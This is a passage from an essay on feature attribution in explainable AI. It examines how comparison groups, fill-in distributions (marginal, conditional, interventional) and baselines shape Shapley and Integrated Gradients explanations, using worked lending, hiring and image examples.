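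This is close to what a Shapley value does with a single reference, where shared features get zero. The philosophical accounts still don't settle which cases to use for comparison, because a foil is an outcome and a comparison group is a set of cases. Suppose a refused applicant asks, "Why was I refused rather than accepted?" Under Lipton's condition, the lender should look for something in this application that an accepted one would lack, but the condition doesn't specify which accepted application to use. The applicant was never accepted, so the lender must either imagine a changed application, as counterfactual methods do, or use other people's features. Hesslow includes comparison objects and describes how they determine the cause, but not how to choose them.

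### What people treat as normal

People rarely state their comparison, so psychologists have studied where it comes from. In *Norm Theory* (1986), Daniel Kahneman and Dale Miller argued that people form a standard of comparison for each event after it happens, by recalling similar events and imagining how this one could have gone differently. The event then seems normal or surprising by that standard. People find it easier to imagine an exceptional circumstance replaced by a routine one than the reverse.

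In one of their examples, two drivers each pick up a hitchhiker and are robbed by him. The first driver almost never picks up hitchhikers and the second often does. Most respondents expected the first driver to feel more regret, but most also expected other people to criticise the second driver more. It is natural to judge regret against what the driver usually does, and blame against what a sensible driver does. Since the robberies are the same, the question itself seems to have changed the norm used for comparison.

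Tim Miller's review *Explanation in Artificial Intelligence* (2019) brought this work to a wide audience in machine learning. It covers more than 250 publications from philosophy, psychology and cognitive science, including those of Lipton, Hesslow, and Kahneman and Dale Miller. Tim Miller complained that most researchers had relied on their own intuitions about what makes a good explanation. Two of his main conclusions were that people ask for explanations relative to some foil, often unstated, and that they select a few causes instead of listing them all. Knowing the foil makes explaining easier, because the explainer can leave out causes common to both outcomes. Merrick and Taly also drew on norm theory when they proposed letting the explainer choose the references.

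Most of this evidence concerns people explaining everyday events to one another, not people reading a chart of attributions, but it suggests a likely misunderstanding. If a lender tells a nurse that her income lowered her score without naming the comparison group, she may assume her income was compared with other nurses' incomes, when the software used everyone in the training data.

Norm theory describes which comparisons come to mind, but these are not necessarily good comparisons. For example, a manager who pictures a normal applicant as a man will notice an applicant's sex only when the applicant is a woman.

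### Rival answers or different questions?

In probability, the rival classes give different answers to the same question. Venn pointed out that their averages don't contradict each other, since each is true of its own class. They conflict only when someone needs a single expectation about one man, such as the English consumptive, who wants to know whether Madeira will help him and can't act on both averages.

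Explanations often do not conflict in this way. In the example of the lender and its eight past applicants, the refused applicant's income lowered the score relative to all accepted applicants and raised it relative to those only just accepted. Both statements are true, just as a town can be one distance from Paris and another from Rome, and someone could sensibly want to know both. Having several explanations is not a defect in such cases.

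No outcome could show that one comparison group was right, and accuracy also cannot decide between two groups, because the attributions against both may be exactly correct. By contrast, an insurer who picks a bad reference class will eventually lose money, and Buchholz can judge a class by its accuracy on new cases.

Giving each group its own question does not, however, resolve every disagreement. The applicant asked only, "Why was I refused rather than accepted?" All accepted applicants and the two who were only just accepted both fit that foil, yet comparison with the first group makes income the main reason, and comparison with the second makes it time in the job. The lender can say that these answer finer questions, but the applicant asked neither of them and still has to decide what to do. Someone has to choose the group, a problem very like Venn's, and if the lender does so without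 saying so, it has also chosen which question to answer.

Conflict also remains when one explanation has to serve several people. Suppose the applicant wants to be compared with those only just accepted, while a branch manager wants to know how the applicant differs from accepted customers in general. A natural compromise is to give the two groups equal weight. Because attributions average in the same way as references, the result is easy to work out:

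| Comparison group | Income | Years in job | Debts | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| All accepted applicants | −7.5 | −1 | −1 | −9.5 |
| Those only just accepted | +2.5 | −4 | −2 | −3.5 |
| Equal mix of the two | −2.5 | −2.5 | −1.5 | −6.5 |

The mixed explanation gives income and time in the job equal weight. Neither the applicant's comparison nor the manager's does, and the applicant would wrongly conclude that income was a weakness relative to people near the threshold. Two separate explanations would serve both readers better, if each can be trusted to find the right one.

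### Objectivism, relativism and pragmatism

Watson (2022), in *Rational Shapley Values*, describes three attitudes to the variety of possible explanations. Objectivism holds that the quality of an explanation doesn't depend on its context. Relativism holds that any explanation is as good as any other. Pragmatism, Watson's own position, holds that there is no single ideal explanation but that some suit a given person and purpose better than others.

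Objectivists have some good examples, so Watson is too quick to think that decades of research have made objectivism untenable. Salmon (1971), in *Statistical Explanation*, imagined a man called John Jones who regularly takes his wife's birth control pills and does not become pregnant. Every man who takes the pills avoids pregnancy, but the pills don't explain why Jones did, whoever is asking, because men who don't take them avoid pregnancy too.

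An ill-chosen comparison group can hide this. For example, a model might output 1 for women who are not on the pill and 0 for everyone else. If Jones is compared with a woman who is not on the pill, the difference to explain is −1. Changing either her sex or her pill use would be enough to lower the output to 0, so the Shapley value divides the −1 equally between the two features, and the pills get −½. If Jones is compared with other men, the pills get 0. An objectivist can say that the comparison with men is better for judging what the pills did for Jones, and that this doesn't depend on anyone's interests.

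The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Wesley Salmon* describes Salmon's later view that explaining an event means showing the causal mechanisms responsible for it. Those mechanisms are the same for everyone. *What Are the Pragmatics of Explanation?* also denies that an explanation's truth depends on a contrast or a relevance relation supplied by the context. An objectivist can add that different people merely want different parts of one complete explanation. For a model with marginal filling-in, the complete explanation might be the list of all single comparisons, from which anyone can calculate the average for any group. But nobody can read a million comparisons, and the list doesn't include the weights needed to summarise them. Objectivism is therefore more convincing about what makes an explanation true than about which explanation to give.

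The case for relativism is stronger than Watson suggests. Watson treats it mainly as a danger and associates it with Paul Feyerabend's "epistemological anarchism". But in the lender's example, the attributions satisfy the Shapley axioms whichever group is used, and no later event will show which group was correct. The organisation that built the model usually decides which question to answer, and may call a group "appropriate" when it is only convenient. A relativist at least admits this. However, relativism makes it hard to say what goes wrong when an auditor compares a man only with other men and concludes that the model ignores sex.

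Pragmatists can attribute the failure to a comparison that didn't fit the auditor's purpose. Watson lists several purposes for an explanation: checking a model for bias, checking that it works properly, learning about the process that produced the data, and advising someone how to change a result. Each purpose leads to a decision, such as whether to sue a lender, and some explanations help more than others with that decision. Watson's method uses a person's beliefs and preferences to select the references.

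Pragmatists can also agree with objectivists that what depends on what is a matter of fact. *A Communication-First Account of Explanation* (2025) assumes only that "why" and "because" communicate relations of dependence, usually causal, and derives several familiar features of explanations from the way conversation works. On this view, the listener's needs affect which of these facts are worth mentioning. The paper also notes that earlier pragmatic theories, including van Fraassen's, were informal.

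Philip Kitcher and Salmon made the classic objection to van Fraassen in *Van Fraassen on Explanation* (1987). They argued that if context can supply any relevance relation, then the positions of the stars can explain the date of President Kennedy's death to someone who believes in astrology. Machine-learning explanations are partly protected against this, because a feature that the model ignores gets zero against every group under marginal filling-in. But nothing similar limits the choice of group. A pragmatist needs reasons to prefer one group beyond the fact that somebody asked for it, and those reasons have to come from the decision at hand and from knowledge of the subject. For example, a loan applicant who can't change jobs for two years has such a reason to prefer one comparison over another, though an applicant who only wants to know why the lender said no may not.

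## How should the left-out features be filled in?

After choosing a comparison group, a lender still has to decide how to combine the group's values with the applicant's. Suppose an explanation treats the applicant's income as known and leaves out their debts. The lender could fill in debts from anyone in the group, or only from people with the same income. It could also estimate what debts people would have if they all received the applicant's income.

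### Three distributions

Let $x_S$ be the known values and $X_R$ the left-out features. The value function is always an average prediction, $v(S) = \mathbb{E}[f(x_S, X_R)]$, but the average runs over different distributions:

| Filling-in | Distribution of $X_R$ | Source of the applicant's missing debts |
|---|---|---|
| Marginal | $P(X_R)$ | Anyone in the group |
| Conditional | $P(X_R \mid x_S)$ | Members of the group with the applicant's income |
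| Interventional | $P(X_R \mid do(x_S))$ | The debts people would have if they received the applicant's income |

The $do$ notation comes from Judea Pearl's theory of causation and marks a value that someone sets rather than observes. For example, rain is more likely when a barometer reads low, but pushing the needle down doesn't change the chance of rain.

Because "interventional" is also a common name for marginal filling-in, Heskes, Claassen and colleagues (2020), in *Causal Shapley Values*, call the third kind "causal".

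The marginal, conditional and interventional distributions coincide when the features are independent and none affects another. When features are correlated, the interventional distribution depends on why they are correlated. If the known features cause the left-out ones and nothing else influences both, setting the known values has the same effect on the left-out features as observing them, so the interventional distribution equals the conditional one. If the left-out features cause the known ones, or some third factor causes both, setting the known values doesn't change the left-out features, so the interventional distribution equals the marginal one. The formulas of Heskes and colleagues show that the marginal and interventional distributions can therefore be equal even when features are correlated, contrary to Watson's claim that the marginal distribution then always differs from both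 others.

### The removal firm's two models

The removal firm's applicant pool is small enough to work through by hand. Merrick and Taly give it two models, one that hires every man and one that hires only men who lift well:

| Male | Good lifter | Share of pool | Sex-only model | Model requiring both |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No | No | 0.1 | 0 | 0 |
| No | Yes | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Yes | No | 0.4 | 1 | 0 |
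| Yes | Yes | 0.5 | 1 | 1 |

The applicant is again a man who lifts well. For the sex-only model, the two simpler value functions are:

| Known features | Marginal $v(S)$ | Conditional $v(S)$ |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0.9 | 0.9 |
| Male | 1 | 1 |
| Good lifter | 0.9 | 1 |
| Both | 1 | 1 |

Only the third row differs, because every good lifter in the pool is a man. With conditional filling-in, each feature gets ½[(1 − 0.9) + (1 − 1)] = 0.05. With marginal filling-in, sex gets ½[(1 − 0.9) + (1 − 0.9)] = 0.10 and lifting gets ½[(0.9 − 0.9) + (1 − 1)] = 0. Conditional filling-in gives lifting half of the total attribution even though the model doesn't use it.

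For the model that requires both, marginal filling-in gave 0.05 to being male and 0.45 to lifting. The model treats the features alike and marginal filling-in ignores the correlation between them, but the attributions still differ because the two traits are not equally common in the pool. With two features, the gap between their attributions equals the gap between their values when each is known alone, here 0.9 for lifting and 0.5 for being male. An older method, QII, draws each left-out feature separately, which also breaks the correlations among the left-out features. It gives 0.075 and 0.475, which also differ by 0.4.

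Interventional filling-in needs a causal story. Suppose sex affects lifting strength and nothing else affects both. Knowing that the applicant is male then raises the chance that he lifts well to 5/9, as in the conditional version, but setting his lifting ability does not change his sex. The results are:

| Filling-in | Sex-only model: sex, lifting | Model requiring both: sex, lifting |
|---|---|---|
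| Marginal | 0.10, 0 | 0.05, 0.45 |
| Conditional | 0.05, 0.05 | 0.028, 0.472 |
| Interventional | 0.10, 0 | 0.078, 0.422 |

If sex and lifting were correlated only because of how the firm advertised the job, the interventional row would equal the marginal one. An analyst can't determine from the pool's frequencies alone which explanation of the correlation is correct.

### The case for breaking correlations

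In *Feature relevance quantification in explainable AI*, Janzing, Minorics and Blöbaum (2019) defend marginal filling-in with an even simpler model, $f(x_1, x_2) = x_1$. The two features always have the same value, which is 0 or 1 with equal probability. For the input (1, 1), conditional filling-in gives each feature an attribution of ¼, because knowing either one reveals the other. Marginal filling-in gives ½ to the first feature and nothing to the second, which the model ignores.

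They distinguish a fact about a person from the number someone types into a program. A rise in income may well reduce a person's debts, but typing a higher income into the program doesn't change the debts field. If we want to know what causes the program's output, the relevant intervention is the typing, so $P(X_R \mid do(x_S)) = P(X_R)$ whatever the causal relations outside the computer. This is why the marginal distribution is called "interventional".

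The same paper reports simulations in which marginal attributions came closer than conditional ones to the right answer for linear models. It defines the right answer as each weight times the feature's distance from its average, which is exactly what marginal filling-in computes for a linear model. *Explaining individual predictions when features are dependent* (Aas, Jullum and Løland, 2019) instead defines the true Shapley values by the conditional distribution, and finds that methods which estimate this distribution come closer to those values. Neither set of tests can show which target is better, because each assumes its own target is correct.

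### The case against impossible inputs

Aas and colleagues argue that if $v(S)$ is meant to be the best guess at the prediction from the known features alone, it should use everything those features reveal about the others. The conditional average is the guess with the smallest expected squared error. They warn that assuming independence "may give very wrong explanations", even for a linear model.

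Marginal filling-in also runs the model on cases that cannot exist, such as Watson's example of a teenage grandmother. *Problems with Shapley-value-based explanations as feature importance measures* (Kumar, Venkatasubramanian and colleagues, 2020) describes a dataset whose third feature is the product of the first two. If the first two keep the explained case's values and the third is drawn from another case, the third will almost never equal their product. The model was not trained on such inputs, so its output for them may be arbitrary, and some rule-based systems may have no output at all. *A Computationally Feasible Framework for Causal Probabilistic Explanation* (2026) points out that marginal values can be undefined when the average includes structurally impossible combinations.

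The strongest demonstration comes from Frye, de Mijolla and colleagues (2020), in *Shapley explainability on the data manifold*. They generated data with 20 features. In 99% of cases, all 20 were noisy readings of the same hidden value, 0 or 1. In the remaining 1%, the first five features were readings of the opposite value. A standard outlier detector found every outlier, so a correct explanation of an outlier should give the five highest attributions to those five features. Marginal explanations failed this test about a quarter of the time with very little noise and about two-thirds of the time with the most noise. Conditional explanations failed far less often. The marginal errors arose because mixing features from two ordinary cases often creates an outlier, so the attributions reflected outliers that the procedure itself had created.

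A defender of marginal filling-in can reply that the detector does give those mixtures these scores. The scores are useful to someone testing the program, but they don't help an engineer who wants to know which five sensors have gone wrong.

Frye and colleagues also respond to the example with two identical features. The models $f = x_1$ and $f = x_2$ give the same prediction for every case that can occur, so it is hard to see why their explanations should differ. In a more realistic version, they trained a neural network to predict income, then adjusted it to reduce its dependence on sex. The two networks gave the same prediction for 98.5% of the data. The marginal attribution for sex, combined over the whole dataset, fell to zero in the adjusted network, while the conditional attributions were similar for both. The zero correctly describes the adjusted network's formula, but it could easily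 reassure someone who cares about the decisions, even though those had hardly changed.

Conditional filling-in is difficult in practice because it needs a distribution for every subset of known features, and data for most subsets are scarce. The lender's refused applicant had an income of 4 and three years in the job. Only one of the eight past applicants shares that income, and none shares both values. Sundararajan and Najmi describe the extreme case, where none of the explained person's values appears anywhere else in the data. Whichever feature comes first then identifies the person and is credited with the whole difference, so every feature gets an equal attribution, regardless of the model. Adding a tiny amount of noise to continuous data is enough to cause this. Averaging over similar cases avoids the problem, but the attributions then depend on how similar the cases must be.

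Researchers therefore model the distribution, for example as a multivariate normal or with a neural network, but these models introduce their own errors. According to *Semiparametric Inference for Conditional Shapley Feature Importance* (2026), recent releases of SHAP for tree models fill in features marginally by default. Packages such as shapr offer conditional estimates, but their measures of a feature's importance across a dataset lack confidence intervals that have been proven reliable.

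### True to the model or true to the data

*True to the Model or True to the Data?* (Chen, Janizek and colleagues, 2020) accepts both marginal and conditional attributions. Marginal attributions credit only the features the model uses, so the paper calls them true to the model. It calls conditional attributions true to the data because they also credit features that carry the same information. The paper includes an experiment for each.

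In the first test, a logistic regression predicted whether Lending Club borrowers would default. For each applicant, the researchers ranked the features by attribution and set them to their averages one after another. The predicted risk fell much faster with the marginal ranking. This result was nearly guaranteed because the model's log odds are a weighted sum of the features, so the marginal attribution is exactly the change in log odds from setting a feature to its average. The test does not account for other features that may change when a real applicant changes one.

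The second experiment used the activity of 1,000 genes in leukaemia patients. The researchers simulated a drug response as the sum of 40 randomly chosen genes plus noise, then fitted a lasso, a linear model that tends to keep one gene from a correlated group and drop the rest. Ranking genes by conditional attribution recovered more of the 40 than ranking them by marginal attribution. This is better evidence, because neither method defines the right answer. But marginal attribution did about as well when the lasso was replaced with an elastic net, a linear model that spreads weight over correlated genes. Fitting the elastic net took seconds, while estimating the conditional values took six hours on a laptop. For learning about the data, changing the model may therefore work better than changing the explanation method.

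Being true to the data also falls short of being true to its causes. Martin and Haufe (2026), in *cc-Shapley*, imagine a patient who eats breakfast before a blood glucose test. The reading is

$$G = 85 + 0.4\,C + 40\,Y + U,$$

where $C$ is the carbohydrate intake, $Y$ is 1 if the patient has diabetes, and $U$ is noise with a standard deviation of 10. Diabetes has a probability of 0.15 and is independent of breakfast. With a reading of 125, the probability of diabetes is about 96% if the intake was 20 and about 3% if it was 60, because a large breakfast explains the high reading. Carbohydrates therefore get a negative attribution when they are high, and a careless reader may conclude that a big breakfast protects against diabetes.

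Martin and Haufe's remedy is to treat the other features as values that someone has set, not observed. Carbohydrates then get zero, which is right about the disease but would be wrong as an explanation of the prediction, since a good model has to lower its estimate when its input includes the breakfast.

### Direct and indirect effects

Heskes and colleagues reject the separation between real features and program inputs. They want an explanation to include the effects that features have on one another in the world. When feature $i$ joins the known set $S$, leaving the features $R$ still unknown, its contribution splits into a direct and an indirect part:

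$$\text{direct} = \mathbb{E}[f(x_{S \cup i}, X_R) \mid do(x_S)] - \mathbb{E}[f(x_S, X_i, X_R) \mid do(x_S)]$$

$$\text{indirect} = \mathbb{E}[f(x_{S \cup i}, X_R) \mid do(x_{S \cup i})] - \mathbb{E}[f(x_{S \cup i}, X_R) \mid do(x_S)]$$

The direct part comes from giving the model the feature's actual value, and the indirect part comes from the shift this value causes in the unknown features. Marginal filling-in never shifts the unknown features, so its indirect part is always zero.

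Suppose a model predicts bicycle rentals as $\beta x_2$, where $x_2$ is the temperature. The model doesn't use the season $x_1$, but the season affects the temperature, whose average in a given season is $\alpha x_1$. Both features average zero over the year. Marginal filling-in attributes the whole prediction to the temperature, while interventional filling-in attributes $\tfrac{1}{2}\alpha\beta x_1$ to the season and the rest to the temperature.

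Conditional filling-in gives the same answer here, but only because the season affects the temperature. If the model instead predicts hotel bookings from the season alone, temperature is the unused feature. Temperature does not change the season, so its interventional attribution is zero. Conditional filling-in still gives temperature a share of the attribution, because it ignores the direction of causation.

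Heskes and colleagues used real bicycle rental data to compare a day in October with one in December. Both were about 13 degrees, and the model predicted 6,117 and 6,241 rentals, respectively. The marginal explanations were nearly identical. The interventional explanations also credited the season, so they could reflect that 13 degrees is cool for October and warm for December. Janzing and colleagues could fairly answer that the model received nearly the same temperature on both days and predicted nearly the same number of rentals. A person planning how many bicycles to put out may still prefer the explanation that includes the season.

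This approach requires causal assumptions. For the rental data, the researchers assumed that the long-term trend comes first, then the season, then the weather. An analyst must also specify whether features at the same level in the causal order influence each other or share a hidden cause.

Some methods go further and average only over orders in which causes come before their effects, so the root cause gets all the credit for its indirect effects. *How important are the genes to explain the outcome* (2026) applies this idea to gene data. Restricting the orders can make the explanation fragile. For example, a model might output 1 when exactly one of two independent binary features is 1. When the output is 1, the ordinary Shapley values are ¼ and ¼. Declaring that the first feature precedes the second changes them to 0 and ½, even if the first has no effect on the second.

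Recent methods try to learn the causal graph from the data. *Causal SHAP* (2025) does this and weights features by the estimated strength of their effects. *Exactly Computing do-Shapley Values* (2026) also works from a learned graph and makes the estimates more accurate. Better calculation does not remove the main uncertainty, though. Martin and Haufe note that people generally can't determine the causal structure from observations alone.

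### Matching the method to the purpose

Watson proposes choosing the filling-in method according to the purpose of the explanation. Marginal filling-in suits auditing, where the analyst wants to know what the model has learned and may accept unrealistic combinations of features, such as a teenage grandmother. For validation, which checks that a model works properly, either marginal or conditional filling-in may fit, though with conditional filling-in the analyst avoids faulting a model for its behaviour on impossible cases. Discovery and planning need interventional filling-in, because both depend on how the world works.

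A proxy for a protected trait is a hard test of the first part of this rule. Suppose a lender's model refuses everyone from one district and ignores ethnicity. Half of all applicants belong to a minority, and 80% of the minority but only 20% of the majority live in that district. The model outputs 1 for a refusal, so its average is 0.5. For a minority applicant from the district, the attributions are:

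| Filling-in | District | Ethnicity |
|---|---|---|
| Marginal | 0.5 | 0 |
| Conditional | 0.35 | 0.15 |
| Interventional, if ethnicity affects where people live | 0.35 | 0.15 |
| Interventional, if only a common cause links them | 0.5 | 0 |

An auditor who follows Watson's rule learns correctly that the model doesn't use ethnicity, but may miss that it rejects minority applicants four times as often. The same problem appears in a milder form in Watson's own audit. He trained a model to imitate COMPAS, a risk score for defendants awaiting trial. Race received more credit with interventional filling-in than with marginal filling-in, because he had assumed that race affects the other features. He still recommended marginal filling-in. Auditing covers at least two questions, whether a model uses a trait and whether its decisions disadvantage people who have it, and Watson's rule is suited only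 to the first.

Conditional attributions don't answer the second question well either, because Kumar and colleagues show that adding a redundant feature changes them. If the lender's data also included a language field that always matched ethnicity, the attribution for ethnicity would drop from 0.15 to 0.10, even with the same model. Comparing the refusal rates, 80% and 20%, is simpler and doesn't depend on which other columns the dataset contains.

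### Why a better group is not enough

Marginal filling-in can produce impossible inputs even when the comparison group is well chosen. It replaces some of each group member's values with values from the explained case, and combining two realistic cases can produce an unrealistic one.

In the dataset where the third feature is the product of the first two, suppose the explained case is (2, 3, 6) and the reference is (1, 4, 4). Both are possible, but all six ways of mixing their values, such as (2, 3, 4) and (1, 4, 6), break the equation. This would happen even if the reference were real, accepted and relevant to the applicant's question. The harm depends on the model, because a linear formula treats a mixture by the same rule as any other input, whereas a neural network may give almost any output.

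Interventional filling-in, which *Causal SHAP* uses to try to prevent impossible data points, reduces the problem but doesn't remove it, because setting an effect doesn't constrain its cause. In the removal firm's pool, setting lifting to "good" and then drawing the applicant's sex can still produce a good lifter who is not male, a combination with probability zero. The same happens in *RelShap* (2026), where one feature is computed from another. If only the computed feature is known, the method draws the other from its marginal distribution, so the two may not match.

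Conditional filling-in avoids such mixtures but can be impossible with some comparison groups. Suppose the firm uses the model that requires both traits, and the successful applicant asks how he differed from the people it turned down. None of those people lifts well. Once his lifting ability is treated as known, nobody in the group matches him, so there are no values of sex to draw from and the value function is undefined.

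## Is there a neutral baseline that suits every question?

Each comparison group discussed so far suits some questions but not others. If a reference carried no information, every explanation could use it, and nobody would have to choose a group. The attributions would then just describe what the case contains.

For images, it seems reasonable to expect one neutral baseline to suit every question. A black image seems to show nothing, so subtracting the model's score for it from the score for a photograph ought to leave the effect of everything in the photograph. Integrated Gradients normally uses a black image as its baseline.

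### Why black pixels get nothing

Let $x$ be the input, $x'$ the baseline and $f$ the model's score for one class. Integrated Gradients gives feature $i$ the attribution

$$A_i(x) = (x_i - x'_i)\int_0^1 \frac{\partial f\big(x' + \alpha(x - x')\big)}{\partial x_i}\,d\alpha.$$

As $\alpha$ goes from 0 to 1, the image changes in a straight line from the baseline to the input. The integral is the average sensitivity of the score to feature $i$ along this path, and the factor in front is how much the feature changes. The attributions add up to $f(x) - f(x')$, which is the efficiency property for a single reference.

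If the baseline is black, a black pixel in the image has the same value as the baseline, so its attribution is zero however sensitive the model is to it. Kavak and Wachinger (2026), in *Do Feature Attributions Need Generative Flows?*, give the example of a dark ski mask, whose pixels may be what the classifier relies on.

A model with two pixels makes the effect easy to calculate. Let brightness run from 0 (black) to 1 (white), and let the model compute $(1 - x_1)x_2$, which is high when the first pixel is dark and the second is bright. For the input (0, 1) the score is 1. Integrated Gradients then gives:

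| Baseline | Score of baseline | Dark pixel | Bright pixel |
|---|---|---|---|
| Black, (0, 0) | 0 | 0 | 1 |
| White, (1, 1) | 0 | 1 | 0 |
| Mid-grey, (½, ½) | 0.25 | 0.375 | 0.375 |
| Reversed, (1, 0) | 0 | 0.5 | 0.5 |

The total to be explained is the same with the black and white baselines, but the explanations are opposite. A mid-grey baseline treats the two pixels alike, but it would give zero attribution to the grey pixels of an elephant. Any single baseline image has the same defect, because pixels that match it get zero attribution.

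Researchers knew this well by 2020, when Pascal Sturmfels, Scott Lundberg and Su-In Lee published a detailed study of baselines for images. According to the summary in *FRInGe* (Martino and Tschiatschek, 2026), Sturmfels and his colleagues argued that each baseline represents a different notion of what it means for a feature to be missing, which is a reason to use many baselines instead of one. Expected Gradients, a method from the same period, averages Integrated Gradients over many baseline images drawn from a dataset. In the two-pixel model, averaging over the black and white baselines gives each pixel ½. But the result now depends on which dataset supplies the images, so the user still has to choose a comparison group.

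### Emptiness in the input

Zero is the usual candidate for an empty input, partly because it is easy to code. Zero means black for raw pixels but the average value for data standardised by subtracting each feature's average, so the same line of code can define two different baselines.

For tabular data, zero is rarely neutral. The lender's refused applicant had an income of 4, three years in the job and debts of 3. When the applicant is compared with someone who has no income, no job history and no debts, the attributions are +20, +6 and −12. But no income is the worst value an applicant can have and no debt is the best, so with this baseline income can never count against an applicant and debt can never count in their favour.

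Even a blank image is not neutral to a classifier. In *Back to the Baseline*, Picard, Boissin and colleagues (2024) reasoned that an image containing no information should produce nearly equal scores for every class. When they fed baseline images to a network, it confidently predicted some class for most of them. Subtracting $f(x')$ therefore subtracts the network's particular response to the blank image. They proposed generating an image for each model that leaves the features in the network's second-to-last layer at zero. This defines "nothing" by the network's internal activity rather than by how the image looks to people.

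A blurred copy of the photograph is a baseline that removes less information than a blank image. It keeps the rough layout and colours but removes the detail, so the attributions measure what the detail adds. They would reveal little about whether the network used the colour of the sky.

The mean input, an invented case with average features, suits the question of how this case differs from an average one. It can stand in for the whole dataset when the model is linear, but with other models it may not even have an average prediction. Hentschel (2026), in *A Canonical Background Distribution for Shapley Attribution*, a working paper, uses the model

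$$f(x) = (x_1 - 1)^2 + x_2,$$

where both features average 0 and have a variance of 1. The mean input (0, 0) has a prediction of 1. But squaring makes large deviations count for more, and the average prediction over all cases is 2. An analyst who uses the mean input and believes that the attributions explain departures from the average prediction is one whole point out, and collecting more data will not help.

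### Emptiness in the output

Some researchers have therefore looked for a neutral prediction. The average prediction is the obvious choice, since it is the best guess for someone who knows the population but nothing about the case. SHAP also uses it as the baseline when the comparison group is the whole dataset. It suits the question "Why is this prediction higher or lower than usual?"

Kumar and colleagues object that the average may be a prediction that nobody receives or expects. The removal firm's second model gives every applicant either 0 or 1, and the average over the pool is 0.5. No applicant scored 0.5, so a rejected applicant has no obvious reason to ask why the score was 0 and not 0.5. People who apply for a job or a loan usually hope to get it, and they compare their result with that outcome.

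The decision boundary, where a classifier switches from one answer to another, fits such questions better. Cosimo Izzo and colleagues put the baseline there in 2021. As Hentschel describes it, their method assumes that each feature only ever pushes the prediction one way, then searches a single line of invented inputs for one that lies on the boundary. The attributions add up to the distance from the boundary, which for the refused applicant is 14 − 16 = −2. (Other methods fill the boundary with counterfactuals generated for each applicant.)

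With more than two classes, there is no single boundary to use. A classifier of handwritten digits separates 5 from 9 in one place and 5 from 4 in another, so "Why 5?" has no answer until someone names the other digit. This is van Fraassen's point about the apple, and it still applies when the question is put mathematically.

A third way to define a neutral output is as maximum uncertainty. Martino and Tschiatschek's FRInGe uses as its reference a prediction that gives every class the same probability. The method starts from the photograph and alters it in small steps, so that the predicted probabilities approach equality by the shortest route. It treats the square roots of the probabilities as the coordinates of a point on a sphere and measures distance along the sphere's surface. For example, the halfway point between a 90%/10% prediction and an even split is about 72%/28%. FRInGe adds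 up the model's sensitivities along the route, much as Integrated Gradients does.

A maximum-uncertainty baseline, at which the model gives every class equal probability, explains why the model favours one class instead of none. That is reasonable for checking an image classifier, but having no preference isn't the same as having no information. A doctor who knows nothing about a patient does not put the chance of a rare disease at 50%. The baseline also depends on how the classes are defined. If a classifier has one class for cats and nine for breeds of dog, equal probabilities mean a 90% chance of a dog. With two classes, maximum uncertainty coincides with a decision boundary at 50%, but a lender that refuses anyone with more than a 5% risk of default has its boundary at 5%.

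Martino and Tschiatschek allow references other than equal probabilities. They call the reference "problem-dependent" and mention that a tie between two chosen classes could serve for a more specific comparison, though users who take that option are again choosing a foil.

### Too many neutral inputs

Fixing the output leaves a further choice, because many different inputs can have the same prediction. Each of these applicants scores exactly 16, which is both the lender's threshold and the average score of its eight past applicants:

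| Reference (income, years, debts) | Income | Years in job | Debts | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| (4, 4, 3) | 0 | −2 | 0 | −2 |
| (6, 3, 5) | −10 | 0 | +8 | −2 |
| (2, 5, 1) | +10 | −4 | −8 | −2 |

All three are perfectly neutral by either standard, and they blame the refusal on time in the job, income and debts respectively.

For a linear model the freedom is complete. Pick any attributions $\phi_j$ that add up to $f(x) - f_0$, where $f_0$ is the neutral prediction, and set each feature of the baseline to

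$$r_j = x_j - \frac{\phi_j}{\beta_j},$$

where $\beta_j$ is the feature's weight. This baseline has the prediction $f_0$ and produces exactly the attributions picked in advance. A lender that may invent its own neutral baseline can therefore give almost any reason it likes, limited only by whether the invented person looks plausible. FRInGe and Izzo's method each add a rule for reaching one particular input, which prevents that kind of abuse, but the rule then shapes the explanation as much as neutrality does.

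### Real cases with an average prediction

Hentschel uses many real people as the baseline. His method keeps only the cases whose predictions lie near the average. It starts with a fixed number of the nearest cases, then slides this window up or down until the group's mean prediction is as close as possible to the average. The resulting group goes into ordinary SHAP software as the background data.

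The whole dataset has the same average prediction, but it mixes very high predictions with very low ones. Hentschel points out that the two groups therefore suit different questions. His group is for explaining why a case differs from cases that the model rates as average. In his example, a case with $x_1$ near its usual value of 0 needs an $x_2$ of about 1 to reach the average prediction of 2, so the neutral cases have an unusually high $x_2$. Across a million explained cases, $x_1$ received +0.62 and $x_2$ received −0.56 on average, whereas using the full population as the comparison group would give both features an average of zero. Using a single invented point with a prediction of 2 gave +1.68 and −1.62, mainly because the point lay far from most of the data.

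The lender's past applicants are few enough to run the method by hand. The window's size matters a good deal:

| Neutral group | Mean score | Income | Years in job | Debts | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| One applicant (16) | 16 | 0 | −2 | 0 | −2 |
| Two (16, 19) | 17.5 | +2.5 | −4 | −2 | −3.5 |
| Three (12, 16, 19) | 15.7 | +5 | −4 | −2.7 | −1.7 |
| Four (12, 16, 19, 21) | 17 | 0 | −2 | −1 | −3 |
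| All eight | 16 | 0 | 0 | −2 | −2 |

Income raises the score by 5 points when the comparison group is three neutral applicants, but has no effect when a fourth is added. The fourth is a high earner with heavy debts, and the comparison with this applicant offsets the other three. An important feature can therefore appear to have no effect even when everyone in the group has a similar prediction, because similar predictions can come from very different circumstances. Eight applicants are far too few for a method like this. With thousands, the result should become stable, though it would still differ from an explanation that uses all applicants as the comparison group.

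When few cases lie near the average, Hentschel recommends widening the window and reporting how far the group's mean prediction is from the target. That check can miss the problem that Kumar and colleagues raised. At the removal firm, a group made up of equal numbers of successful and rejected applicants has a mean score of 0.5, so the reported gap would be zero even though nobody in the group scores close to 0.5.

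Hentschel also tested the method on 1,797 small images of handwritten digits, with a network that was right 98% of the time. On a standardised scale, the output for a black image was 2.13 away from the average output, and the output for the mean image was 0.83 away. A random sample of 100 images came within 0.27 of the average, and 100 images selected by his method came within 0.16. Different random samples of 100 gave attributions that varied by about 10% and agreed on about 92% of the ten most important pixels. His method removes that variation because it always selects the same 100 images for a given dataset and model.

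These improvements are useful to anyone who has already decided to explain departures from the average. They can't justify that decision, because distance from the average output only measures how well the method achieves its own aim. Repeatability doesn't justify it either, since a black image also gives the same result every time. Hentschel treats the average as one reference level among several and describes a version for decision boundaries. "Canonical" is therefore a strong word for the default, though the general approach of choosing a prediction level and then finding real cases near it is sound.

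### How much the baseline matters in practice

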